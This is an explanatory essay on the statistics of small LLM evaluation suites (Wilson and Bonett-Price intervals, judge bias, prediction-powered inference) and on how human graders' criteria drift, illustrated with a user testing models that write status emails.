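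Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how often such intervals contain the true pass rate. They generated 80,000 sets of results, with between 3 and 100 tasks, from invented models whose pass rates were known. Even with 100 tasks, the textbook 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval remained reliable on the smallest sets, as did a simple Bayesian interval, which starts from the assumption that all pass rates are equally likely.

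All these formulas assume that the tasks are a random sample and that n counts separate tasks. If Marta picked mostly bad weeks, her interval describes bad weeks rather than her weeks in general. Three criteria applied to 30 emails give 90 verdicts, but an email that fails one criterion often fails another, so she should still use n = 30. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages tripled the standard error, which sets the width of the interval.

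### Methods for fewer than 100 tasks

The most thorough comparison of methods for small suites comes from Ian Arawjo, one of the researchers behind EvalGen. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents evalstats, a free Python package that reads a spreadsheet of results and picks a suitable method. It uses the Wilson interval for a single pass rate and the Bonett-Price interval for the difference between two models on the same pass-or-fail tasks. It has other methods for scores with more than two levels.

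Arawjo chose these methods by simulation. For single pass rates, Arawjo simulated models with true rates from 2% to 98% and ran 2,000 trials for each combination of rate and suite size. Arawjo also drew small samples from large sets of real benchmark results and treated the full set's average as the truth. The table shows how often a 95% interval contained the true rate.

| Interval and data | 15 tasks | 30 tasks | 50 tasks | 100 tasks |
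|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap, simulated | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| Bootstrap, real | 86% | 91% | 94% | 95% |
| Wilson, simulated | 96% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Wilson, real | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

The popular bootstrap method draws new sets of results from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, and measures how much the average varies. It can't produce a failure that the original results don't contain. A model with a true pass rate of 95% has a 46% chance of passing 15 tasks in a row, and every redrawn set will then score 100% too. Arawjo strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 tasks. They did less badly on real data than in the simulations, which included many extreme pass rates. Still, Marta has no reason to use them, because the Wilson interval is better and easier to calculate.

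The package reports no statistics for fewer than 15 tasks. Arawjo describes this cutoff as only loosely based on the simulations. A Wilson interval for ten tasks is still valid but too wide for most decisions.

### Comparing two models task by task

Suppose model A passes 24 of the 30 tasks and model B passes 18. From the totals alone, A leads by 20 points, with a textbook interval from −3 to 43 points, so B might really be the better model. Both rows of this table have those totals:

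| Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

Tasks on which the models get the same result don't help Marta choose. If the models were equally good, each remaining task would be like a coin toss. In the top row A wins all six, and six tosses land the same way only 3% of the time. In the bottom row A wins 10 of 14, and a split at least that uneven happens 18% of the time. Both rows have the same totals, but only the top row is good evidence that A is better.

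The Bonett-Price interval uses the same information. If a is the number of tasks that only A passes and b the number that only B passes, then d = (a − b)/(n + 2), and the interval is:

d ± 1.96√(((a + b + 2)/(n + 2) − d²)/(n + 2))

This gives a range of 3 to 35 points for the lead in the top row and −5 to 42 points in the bottom row. The method is conservative. In Arawjo's simulations, it detected a real difference in 20% of cases, compared with 24% for a Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, but in the worst case its intervals contained the true value 92% of the time, compared with 89% for the Bayesian method.

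Comparing task by task helps most when the same tasks are hard for both models. If their scores across tasks have a correlation of 0.5, comparing this way halves the variance of the difference, as doubling the number of tasks would. Miller's example gives a reduction of a third, but that is an arithmetic error, since 1/6 − 2 × 1/24 is 1/12, not 1/9.

With more than two candidates, the highest scorer is more likely to have been lucky. Arawjo tested eight prompts for sorting support tickets on 120 tickets, then repeatedly drew samples of 20 tickets. In 43% of samples, the top-scoring prompt was not the best one overall. After correcting for comparisons between all 28 pairs of prompts, 20 tickets were enough to rule out even the worst prompt in only 3% of samples. With 80 tickets, that rose to 97%.

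### Repeated runs

*evalci* (2026), which describes another statistics package, warns that two runs of the same model can differ in score by more than the published gap between two models.

Repeating each task and averaging its results reduces this variation, but not the variation that comes from the choice of tasks. Miller considers a case where the chance of passing a task is spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Two runs per task cut the variance of the overall score by a third, four runs cut it by half, and more runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds. Marta would therefore learn more from running 60 weeks once, which halves the variance, than from running 30 weeks twice. But repeated runs need no new notes, and they show whether a failure was a fluke.

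Marta shouldn't count four runs of 30 tasks as 120 results. In Miller's example, doing this would make the interval only about 70% as wide as it should be. Mistakes of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Miller also advises against lowering a model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, just to get steadier scores. That changes the model's behaviour, and Marta wants to test the model as she uses it.

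### Held-out grades

A score is also misleading if it comes from the same emails Marta used to choose what she is testing. Suppose a model writes 20 checks that are no better than guessing, and she tries them on ten graded emails. Each check has about a 5% chance of matching at least eight of her ten grades. If the checks' results are independent, there is about a 68% chance that at least one will match that many. She would keep that check, though its score of at least 80% would be luck. Testing it on held-out grades would show that it is useless.

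Ten held-out grades can show that a check is useless, but they can't measure precisely how accurate a good one is. If a check matches nine of the ten, the 95% Wilson interval for its agreement rate is 60% to 98%.

The same problem affects prompts. Suppose Marta tries eight versions of her Friday prompt on 20 old weeks, and all eight have a true pass rate of 80%. If their results vary independently, the best version will score about 92% on average. Because she tests them all on the same weeks, their results will tend to rise and fall together, which makes this overestimate smaller but doesn't remove it. She may also have added instructions to fix faults in those emails. To find out how good the chosen prompt is, she needs to test it on weeks she hasn't used. A prompt tuned with model A will also give A an advantage over a model she tries later.

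Choosing tasks to detect a decline takes similar care. If Marta picks 30 tasks because her model passed them in March, some of those passes were lucky, so the score will tend to fall on the next run even if the model hasn't changed. Rerunning the chosen tasks in March gives her a fair baseline.

### High agreement with a judge is not enough

When a model judge supplies the pass counts, its mistakes can favour one model. Suppose Marta passes the same 21 weeks for models A and B. Her judge agrees with her on all of A's emails, but it tends to pass long emails, and it passes six of B's that she failed. The judge matches 54 of her 60 grades, which gives a respectable Cohen's κ of 0.74 (κ measures agreement, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement). But by its count B wins 27 to 21, with six tasks gained and none lost, and the coin-toss test would make this look like a real difference.

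Arawjo used simulations to measure how often judge scores lead a test to report a false difference between groups. Each simulation started with human scores that had no real difference between the groups, then added random errors and biases, such as a preference for one group or for longer answers, to produce judge scores. A standard test should wrongly report a difference in 5% of such cases, but on the raw judge scores it did so in about 15% on average.

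On a five-level scale, the risk was highest when agreement between judge and human was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range researchers usually call "almost perfect". It returned to 5% only when agreement was above 0.99. The likely reason is that a consistent judge repeats its bias often enough for the test to detect it, whereas noise would mask the bias. For pass-or-fail scores, higher agreement reduced the risk, but a strongly biased judge with a κ of 0.81 still produced a false difference about 37% of the time. These rates depend on how much bias Arawjo put in, so Marta can't use them to estimate how likely her own judge is to mislead her.

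Arawjo also gives an example with real judges, in which six models scored 860 essays by English learners on four topics. Their average score agreed reasonably well with human raters (0.66). The judges' scores differed between topics by a highly significant amount, with a probability of 0.0002 that chance alone would produce a difference so large. For the human scores of all the essays, that probability was 0.47. Arawjo had picked these topics because their human scores were nearly equal, so the example shows that a decent judge can produce false findings but doesn't show how often this happens.

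### Correcting the judge's score

Marta can correct a judge's score by grading a random sample herself. The method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any kind of machine prediction:

corrected pass rate = judge's rate on all outputs − (judge's rate on the sample − user's rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge passed 82 of 100 emails. Marta draws 25 of them at random and grades them without looking at the judge's verdicts. The judge passed 20 of the 25 (80%) and Marta passes 17 (68%), so the judge's pass rate was 12 points too high. The corrected estimate for all 100 emails is 82% − 12 points = 70%.

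The 12 points come from only 25 emails, and another 25 might have given 4 points or 20. The interval has to include this uncertainty as well as the variation in the judge's verdicts:

± 1.96√(variance of the judge's errors / size of the sample + variance of its verdicts / number of outputs)

An error is +1 when the judge passes an email that Marta fails, −1 when it fails one that she passes, and 0 when they agree. Different errors can add up to the same 12 points, so the width of the interval depends on how often they disagree:

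| What Marta uses | Estimate | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge wrongly passes 3 of the 25 and wrongly fails none | 70% | 55% to 85% |
| Judge wrongly passes 5 and wrongly fails 2 | 70% | 48% to 92% |
| Her 25 grades alone | 68% | 50% to 86% |

In the top row, the judge makes her estimate more precise. In the middle row, it makes so many errors that she would be better off ignoring it. By Arawjo's rule of thumb, a judge is worth using if the squared correlation between its scores and the person's is at least 0.4, and not worth using if it is below 0.2. The judges in the top and middle rows have squared correlations of 0.53 and 0.09.

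A refined version, PPI++, gives less weight to a poor judge, but it has to estimate that weight from the same few human grades. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proves that PPI++ can do worse than human grades alone unless the judge is good enough for the sample size. Arawjo's package adjusts the weight for small samples and requires at least 15 human grades, though it comes with advice to collect 30.

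Another correction uses the judge's coverage and false failure rate. In the top row of the table, the judge caught 5 of the 8 bad emails and failed no good ones. If it failed 18% of all 100 emails, about 18/0.625 = 29% were bad, so 71% were good. Chen, Lu and colleagues proved that with large samples this estimate varies more than the prediction-powered one (*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, 2026).

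The sample has to be random because Marta uses it to estimate the judge's errors on all 100 emails. Suppose the judge wrongly passed 12 of the 100. If she grades the 25 that look most suspicious and finds ten of those errors, she will subtract 40 points from the judge's pass rate instead of 12, and get 42% instead of 70%. If she grades emails that she used to improve the judge's prompt, she will probably subtract too little, because the judge now does unusually well on them. To compare two models, she should draw the weeks at random and grade both models' emails for each. The method also assumes her grades are correct, although she might grade the same email differently next month.

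### What 15, 30 and 100 tasks can show

The table gives the Wilson interval for a model that passes 80% of its tasks, and the smallest true gap between two models that Marta would have an 80% chance of detecting. The gaps are only a rough guide because they come from Miller's formula, assuming evenly spread task difficulty and a correlation of 0.5 between the models.

| Tasks | Interval for a score of 80% | Detectable gap, one run | Detectable gap, four runs |
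|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 55% to 93% | 47 points | 30 points |
| 30 | 63% to 90% | 33 points | 21 points |
| 100 | 71% to 87% | 18 points | 11 points |

Fifteen tasks are enough to reject a model that is clearly unsuitable. A model that passes only 5 has a true pass rate between 15% and 58%, while one that passes all 15 is probably above 80%. If two models pass 12 and 10, Marta has learned almost nothing about which is better, and either could be much better than the other.

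With 30 tasks she can detect a gap of 20 to 30 points, or a serious decline. If her usual model fails six tasks in September that it passed in March, and passes none that it failed before, chance is an unlikely explanation. One or two new failures are not evidence of a decline, though she could run those tasks again.

With a hundred tasks, she can detect gaps of 10 to 20 points between models. If two models are too close to separate, she can reasonably choose the cheaper one. Detecting a five-point gap would take more than 500 tasks with four runs each, and collecting that many would take about ten years at one task every Friday.

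Rare but serious failures are hard to rule out at any of these sizes. If none of 30 emails criticises a colleague, the true rate could still be as high as 11%, and after 100 clean emails it could still be nearly 4%. However well a model scores, Marta should read each email before she sends it.

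## Criteria drift: how people's standards changed as they graded

All these calculations assume that Marta means the same thing by "good" when she grades the first email and the thirtieth. But by the twentieth, she may reject emails for a fault she let pass in the third, because she only realized in between that it bothers her. This is criteria drift, a change in a person's criteria, or in how they interpret them, that comes from grading outputs. Shankar and colleagues coined the term after watching people use EvalGen, their tool for choosing checks with the help of a user's grades.

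### The EvalGen study

The researchers recruited participants through a Twitter post and took the first nine who had built products or company software on language models. The group included software engineers, machine-learning scientists, startup executives and consultants. Each used the tool over Zoom for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud.

GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. The prompt's other instructions were to return a bulleted list, use only entities found in a source like Wikipedia, and not extract hashtags. Participants could change all this. Three edited the prompt, and one of them changed the task to judging the tweets' sentiment.

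Six participants began with criteria that GPT-4 suggested, and a seventh wrote one criterion before asking for suggestions. The other two started by grading five to ten outputs. Everyone graded while EvalGen built its checks. Some stopped after ten grades, and others went on for ten minutes.

Shankar and colleagues saw that participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but also needed to grade outputs, and say what was wrong with the bad ones, to find their criteria. Five of the nine participants sounded unsure as they graded, saying things like "I guess". One who had skipped the early grading said afterwards that the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first. Another, who had graded first, found rules that weren't in the prompt.

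People can start grading without written criteria, as two did with their first outputs. But these early grades are provisional, and several participants wanted to go back and change theirs.

At the end, each of the nine participants rated how far they felt the checks matched their grades, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Shankar and colleagues give uncertainty about one's own criteria as the main reason for low confidence, but the individual ratings don't clearly support this. The five people who sounded unsure gave 5, 5, 5, 2 and 1 (average 3.6), and the other four gave 6, 4, 3 and 3 (average 4.0), which is no real difference in so small a group. Some low ratings may have had another cause, such as checks that misread a criterion.

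### New criteria and new readings of old ones

The changes were of two kinds. Some participants wanted to add a criterion after they saw a new type of bad output. Marta would do this if an email cheerfully offered to "jump on a call" and she had no rule about such offers. Her earlier grades would then be in doubt too, because she may have passed emails with the same fault before she was looking for it.

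Participants also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two wanted the extracted entities to be proper nouns, and at first they failed any output with even one that wasn't. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. This kind of drift is harder to notice because the wording may not change. "The entities are proper nouns" could describe either standard. If Marta starts grading "sounds like me" more leniently, her rubric will look the same.

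Shankar and colleagues list the same five participants under both kinds of drift. A sixth began to rethink the criterion about hashtags. The nine participants were volunteers who had answered a post about this problem. Even if they had been a random sample, five out of nine would be compatible with a true share from 27% to 81%, by the Wilson formula.

One participant resisted the drift by twice giving an output a bad grade just to be consistent with earlier grades, despite not believing it was bad. These grades made the participant's standard look more stable than it was, and EvalGen would have used them to choose checks for a standard the participant no longer held.

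### Three reasons for a change

Marta's list of criteria can change while her standard stays the same, because she notices a preference she already had but hadn't written down. For example, she winces at the offer to "jump on a call" and realises that she would have deleted that line at any time in the past five years.

She can also change her mind. Suppose she wanted every email to open with the week's problems, but after reading ten of them, she wants the launch date first because the director looks for it first. Her earlier grades were right by the standard she had then.

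She may instead relax her standard to suit the model. If every email runs to about 170 words and she is tired of failing them all, she may raise her limit from 150 to 180. To check whether her preference has really changed, she can imagine a model that easily writes good emails of 140 words. If she would then want the old limit back, she still prefers shorter emails and had only given up on getting them.

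The move from "all" to "most" could have any of these explanations. Shankar and colleagues write that participants reinterpreted criteria to fit the model's behaviour better, which could mean that they lowered their standards. But the two participants may also have noticed that their criterion was stricter than the task and corrected it. The prompt asked for well-known entities that appear in a source like Wikipedia, which "football" does, and didn't require proper nouns. The change was also smaller than it sounds, because as long as the model listed no more than three entities per tweet, "most" allowed one wrong entity out of three but none out of two.

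The study's design makes it hard to separate the reasons for the drift. Most participants started from GPT-4's suggestions, so some of what looks like drift may have been people replacing GPT-4's reading of a criterion with their own. They also didn't need lists of entities from tweets themselves, and had to learn the task while deciding what they wanted from it. Marta has written status emails for years, so she may have less to learn about the task and what she wants from it.

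The study shows that criteria can change within 40 minutes, even among people who build this kind of software for a living, but not why. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask participants each time their criteria changed, or show them a better model's output and see whether they returned to their old standard.

### Concept evolution

Machine-learning researchers had described something similar ten years earlier. People who train a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, first have to label examples by hand. Their idea of the category can change as they label, which Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues called "concept evolution" in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning* (2014). Someone deciding which web pages are about travel may not think about airport parking until a page about it turns up. If that person accepts the first such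 page and rejects the fifth, the classifier learns from contradictory labels. *Machine Teaching* (2017) counts this among the problems that slow model building but that traditional machine learning doesn't address.

*Better Machine Learning Through Data* (Amershi, 2016) gives figures from a test in which nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 pages twice, four weeks apart. On average, they gave a page the same label 81.7% of the time, so about 37 of the 200 labels changed. For six of the nine, a statistical test found that the changes went more in one direction than the other. Careless slips should move about as many pages from "yes" to "no" as from "no" to "yes", so the imbalance suggests that these experts' standards had changed.

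The proposed remedy was structured labelling, which Amershi illustrates with cats. An ordinary tool offers two piles, "cat" and "not cat". Structured labelling lets people make named groups inside each pile, such as lions or posters with a cat on them. Someone who later decides that lions count as cats can move the whole group at once. A second version of the tool also recommends groups and shows similar items. People revised more labels and labelled more consistently with these tools than with the ordinary one, and they preferred working this way.

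More revision goes with more consistency here because people revise their old labels to match their current view. Marta could get a similar effect in a spreadsheet by tagging each doubtful email with the reason she is unsure, such as "names a colleague" or "gives the old date too". Once she decides how to treat one of these issues, she can find and regrade all the emails with that tag.

Teachers, too, often update a rubric to cover common errors as they work through a pile of assignments, according to research on the marking tool Gradescope that Shankar and colleagues cite. They may then re-mark earlier assignments so that a student's grade doesn't depend on whether the teacher marked their work before or after the change.

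Unlike web pages and homework, Marta's emails come from the model she is testing. The web pages exist whatever the labeller thinks of them, and the classifier comes later. If Marta adapts her standard to the emails she reads, she adapts it to how that model writes, and a model that writes differently may then look worse than it is.

### Whether criteria ever settle

Shankar and colleagues also conclude that nobody can completely determine their criteria before judging outputs. They doubt that more time would have fixed this, because participants changed their criteria in response to what the model wrote, and new outputs could always prompt further changes. They compare this to courts, which keep refining the law as cases come in, and to the Supreme Court justice who wrote in 1964 that he knew obscene material when he saw it.

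The first part of the claim is convincing if "completely" is taken literally, since nobody can foresee every fault. But people can write down many of their criteria in advance. GPT-4 suggested criteria from the prompt alone, and participants usually deleted some and added only one or two of their own. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by how well the suggestions matched what they wanted.

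The second part doesn't follow from the evidence. If criteria depend on outputs, they may change when the outputs change, but that doesn't mean they keep changing while the outputs stay much the same. New types of failure should become rarer as Marta reads more emails. A fault that occurs in one email out of ten has only a 4% chance of not appearing in the first 30. For a fault that occurs in one out of a hundred, the chance is 74%, so she will still find new faults, but less and less often until she tries a model with different ones.

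Reinterpreting old criteria has no such natural limit, but each borderline case that Marta decides and writes down leaves one fewer to decide. The comparison with courts supports this view about as well as the opposite one, because earlier rulings settle most new cases and people argue mostly about the unusual ones.

A proper test of whether people's standards ever settle would follow the same people through many sessions and count the changes in each. The closest evidence comes from the experts who labelled 200 pages twice. They had far more practice than anyone in the EvalGen study, and the labels of six out of nine still shifted. But they gave their first labels before their idea of the category had fully formed, so their second set of labels would differ from those early ones even if the idea had settled for good halfway through the first session. The result is a good reason not to treat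 200 labels from a single pass as one standard, but it doesn't show whether a standard ever stops changing.

### Before and after seeing outputs

If reading outputs shapes people's criteria, they should write different criteria before and after reading some. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*. They recruited five dietitians, five maths teachers and ten lay users who had seen a dietitian or had help from a tutor or teaching assistant. Each person worked on three prompts from their field, such as a request for dietary advice from a woman with Crohn's disease. They spent about 10 minutes writing criteria from the prompt alone. Then they read three models' answers for about 15 minutes and revised or added criteria. Five language models went through the same steps.

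The total number of criteria was similar in both phases, but their topics changed. The table shows some of the larger shifts, averaged per person or model. The last column counts only criteria they added or revised after reading the answers.

| Who and what about | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians, understandable wording | 0 | 4.2 |
| Dietitians, visual layout | 0 | 1.4 |
| Maths teachers, visual layout | 0 | 1.8 |
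| Dietitians, asking the user follow-up questions | 2.6 | 0.6 |
| Models (nutrition), managing a diet | 3.6 | 8.2 |

The dietitians first wrote criteria based on their professional knowledge, such as limits on added sugar. They wrote nothing about clear wording until they saw the answers. They surely didn't start valuing clarity in those 15 minutes, so they seem to have discovered a preference they already had. The fall in criteria about follow-up questions is harder to interpret. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that the answers may have narrowed people's attention. But the dietitians had already written those criteria, so they had no reason to repeat them.

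People also tended to ask for what the answers already contained. After reading an answer that opened by calling a breakfast cereal a poor choice, a dietitian added a criterion that answers should give such a verdict right away. After reading neatly organised answers, experts and models joined the lay users in setting criteria for headings and lists. Szymanski and colleagues therefore ask whether drift is partly overfitting. In machine learning, a model overfits when it matches its training data so closely that it does badly on new data. An overfitted criterion would describe the few answers a person happened to read but be a poor guide for grading others.

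It can be hard to tell whether a new criterion reflects a real preference or only fits the examples. After an answer recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, one dietitian added a rule against both. Read literally, the rule bans two diets and would miss the next fad. But the same dietitian also had a rule against ketogenic diets and intermittent fasting, so the dietitian probably had a general objection and worded it too narrowly. To check whether a new criterion has this problem, Marta can ask what else she would reject for the same reason.

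Reading the same answers could also lead people to consider the same point but set different standards for it. In the task about quadratic equations, one maths teacher added that an answer should not describe what the discriminant does (a number that shows how many solutions an equation has). Another teacher, who read the same three answers, wanted more about the discriminant's implications.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the change was overfitting. Everyone in a field saw the same answers, and nobody applied the new criteria to fresh ones. There was also no comparison group that spent another 15 minutes with only the prompt, and people would have changed some criteria anyway. Since the researchers asked people to revise or add criteria, they were bound to see changes. A better test would give two groups different answers to the same prompt. Criteria that appeared in both groups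 would be less likely to come from the quirks of particular answers.

Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before they see any outputs. They also draw on teaching, where teachers are often advised to write the rubric before reading students' work. Teachers can follow this advice and still revise their rubrics while marking. Marta can likewise write her list first and add to it later, and if she keeps the first version, she can see which criteria came from the emails. Szymanski and colleagues worry less about outputs influencing lay users, because a lay user's job is to react to them. Marta is both the expert on her project and the user of the emails, so both recommendations apply to her.

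### Borderline cases

Some tools deliberately prompt people to change their criteria. In *Agile Deliberation*, Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) built one for people who want a classifier for a subjective category of images, such as "healthy food". They modelled it on how professional content moderators work, who write a first definition and then search for images that it doesn't clearly cover. One team had to decide whether an industrial site turned into a park belonged among "beautiful images".

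The tool first splits the category into smaller ones, such as fresh fruit or fried fast food, and the user decides which to include. It then shows a handful of borderline images that raise the same doubt, for example salads with creamy dressing. The user labels each one and can comment on it, perhaps to say that a light drizzle is fine. A language model uses the comments to write several new definitions, and the tool picks one by this rule:

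next definition = the candidate with the highest F1 score on all the user's labels so far

A high F1 score means few wrong acceptances and few wrong rejections. The rule gives labels from the first round the same weight as labels from the last. If the user changes their mind between rounds, a definition that fits their new view may score lower than one that fits the old labels. The tool therefore handles gaps in a definition better than changes of mind, unless the user edits the definition by hand.

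Nine people from the researchers' organisation, none of them professional moderators, tested the tool over 18 sessions of about 90 minutes each. Each person defined one category with the tool and another by hand, using an image search engine. The categories were "healthy food" and "paid to play", which covers clickbait images that promise unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. After about 45 minutes on each definition, the participant labelled 200 new images. The table gives F1 scores for how well three definitions matched those labels.

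| Category and method | Short starting description | Expanded by a model alone | User's final definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, with the tool | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Healthy food, with the tool | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 |

With the tool, the final definitions beat the starting descriptions by about 10 points. This gain doesn't measure drift, because nobody labelled the 200 images before working on the definition. The users may have held the same view from the start and only found better words for it.

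In the "healthy food" rows, the starting description matched the labels of people who worked by hand far better than those of people who used the tool (0.82 against 0.48). The detailed scores imply that the group working by hand accepted roughly twice as many images as healthy as the tool group did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to differences between the participants, which is quite possible with only four or five people in each group. But seeing many creamy salads in a session could also make someone stricter about what counts as healthy. There was no such gap for "paid to play", which is evidence against this second explanation but doesn't rule it out.

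Wang and colleagues didn't have participants define the same category twice, because they assumed that the first session would leave participants with a clear idea of the category's boundary and bias the second. That assumption is in tension with the view that criteria never settle, but they didn't test it.

All nine participants preferred the tool and reported less effort and stress than when they worked by hand. One said it was hard to search for images that would contradict a definition without knowing its boundaries. People who searched by hand often stuck to one kind of doubtful case, such as healthy food served with fried food.

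Marta can ask a model for borderline emails in the same way. "The import that Priya ran on Tuesday lost 300 records" is accurate and contains no insult, but the director will know whom to blame. It's unclear whether this passes her criterion about criticising colleagues. She may find that she already has a firm opinion, or she may have none until she decides. In the second case, she is forming a new preference rather than discovering or changing an old one. She should write down her decision, since she'll have no other record of it next month.

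### Experts on a chatbot project

Researchers set up the sessions for all these studies, but *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) describes a real project. Szymanski spent 12 weeks inside a university team that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on their teaching. The developers drafted criteria from good-practice guides they found online, then held three workshops in which pairs of teaching experts revised the criteria.

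The experts first made the criteria more descriptive. They then reviewed the chatbot's answers alongside a model judge's scores. Where they disagreed with the judge, they clarified the wording, adjusted the scales or added context. These edits were mostly minor, and the experts made no major changes after trying out the chatbot themselves.

This is much less drift than the EvalGen study might suggest, but the experts had little opportunity for more. They couldn't rerun the judge to see what an edit did, though one of them asked to. They had only 90 minutes and a draft that other people had written, and some kept confusing judging the criteria with judging the chatbot. Marta can rerun her judge as often as she likes, which will make it easier to improve her criteria, but also easier to keep adjusting them until her favourite model does well.

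The developers later changed the criteria for a reason unrelated to what the experts wanted. They were comparing their chatbot with a standard GPT model, and when nearly every answer got a perfect score on a criterion, they took this as a sign that the criterion might not be important and tried another. This makes sense if the only aim is to tell two models apart, but Marta should keep her rule against criticising colleagues even if all her candidates obey it, because the next model she tries may break it.

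## Telling a changed standard from an inconsistent grade

Suppose Marta passed an email in March and fails the same email in June. Her standard may have changed, but people also reverse their grades by accident. Grading noise is inconsistency between a person's grades of the same output when their standard has not changed. The emails she read just before can also affect her grade, and she may never have had a settled opinion about this one. Each cause needs a different response:

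| Cause | What happened | What Marta should do |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria drift | She wants something new, or now notices a fault she used to miss | Update the rubric |
| Grading noise | She misread the email or hurried | Keep the rubric and grade the email again |
| Order | The previous emails made this one look better or worse | Grade it again among different emails |
| No settled preference | She doesn't much care either way | Stop counting it for or against a model |

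If she mistakes a slip for drift, she will rewrite a rubric that was fine. She will mix her old standard with her new one if she treats drift as a slip and averages the two grades.

### A repeat test after three days

A small October 2026 test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) gives an idea of how often people reverse themselves. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A model had written one answer with access to personal details about them and the other without. Participants could call either answer much or slightly better, or say the two were about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%).

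| First judgement | Same answer preferred again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |

The researchers left out slight preferences as too inconsistent when they tested models that predict people's choices. It makes sense that weak preferences are less stable, but in samples this small a 15-point gap would appear by chance about one time in six.

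The test is close to Marta's situation because people judged answers to their own questions. But with only seven or eight comparisons per person, one or two erratic people could account for much of the disagreement. The 32% also includes anyone who barely changed their mind, moving from "slightly better" to "about the same".

### What noise alone would produce

Noise alone could explain a reversal rate of 32%. Suppose each person has a fixed preference and each judgement goes wrong with probability e. Two judgements of the same pair disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

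P(disagree) = e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e)

If this equals 0.32, e is 0.20, so someone who picks the wrong answer one time in five will contradict themselves almost one time in three without changing their mind. By the same formula, e is about 0.15 for the strong preferences and 0.29 for the slight ones. Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) work through the 0.32 example for people choosing between gambles in *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*.

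The calculation assumes that there are only two possible answers, that the true preference stays the same, and that errors are independent, with the same probability both times and a probability below one half. The option "about the same" adds a third answer, so 0.20 is only a rough estimate.

Errors may not be independent either. Marta might overlook a missing fact in the same long paragraph both times, or repeat a wrong grade because she remembers giving it. Shared errors make her grades agree, which hides some of the noise. If r is the correlation between the two errors, the formula becomes:

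P(disagree) = 2e(1 − e)(1 − r)

With r at 0.25, the same 32% implies an error rate of 0.31 instead of 0.20.

The error rate also limits how well a model judge can match a person's grades. The best model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted strong preferences with 72.8% accuracy, which the paper describes as approaching people's own consistency of 73.9%. But under the noise model, a perfect predictor would be right about 85% of the time, because it would miss only when the person erred. If Marta's judge agrees with her as often as she agrees with herself, it may still have room to improve.

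Real changes of mind could also produce 32% disagreement, even if nobody made any errors. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, separate the two by asking each question at least twice within a session and again in later sessions. They treat reversals within a short session as noise. If w is the share of reversals within a session and d the share between sessions, the same assumptions give:

share of true preferences that changed = (d − w) / (1 − 2w)

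If Marta reversed 18% of her grades within an afternoon and 32% between March and June, about 22% of her true verdicts would have changed. The three-day test had no repeats within a session, so its results can't be separated into noise and real change. Birnbaum and Wan cite earlier experiments with gambles in which people reversed more choices between sessions far apart than between sessions close together. Constant, independent noise wouldn't produce that pattern, so some preferences had probably shifted.

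The direction of the reversals is another clue, as it was for the experts who labelled the same web pages twice. Birnbaum and Bahra give an invented example with 14 reversals in one direction and 2 in the other, which is too lopsided to be noise. If nearly all of Marta's reversals went from good to bad, she would probably have become stricter.

### When there may be no preference to measure

Both calculations assume that a true preference exists. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often false of the ratings companies use to train language models. They looked for repeated ratings in PRISM, a public dataset in which people scored models' replies. In 683 pairs of ratings, the same person had scored nearly identical material twice, and in 136 of these (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, the reply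 and the model were exactly the same. The researchers sorted these 44 into four categories:

| Category | Cases | Example of one person's scores | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no opinion, but the person answers anyway | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for a friendly reply to "Hello" | Discard or give less weight |
| Constructed preference: an opinion formed on the spot | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about a celebrity as a role model | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
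| Measurement artifact: confusion or inattention | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | Use it |

The researchers selected only pairs with very different scores, so the 25 cases don't show that 57% of ratings lack an opinion behind them. The last two categories have only four cases and one case, respectively. Some cases may also overlap, since three different scores for one greeting make three pairs.

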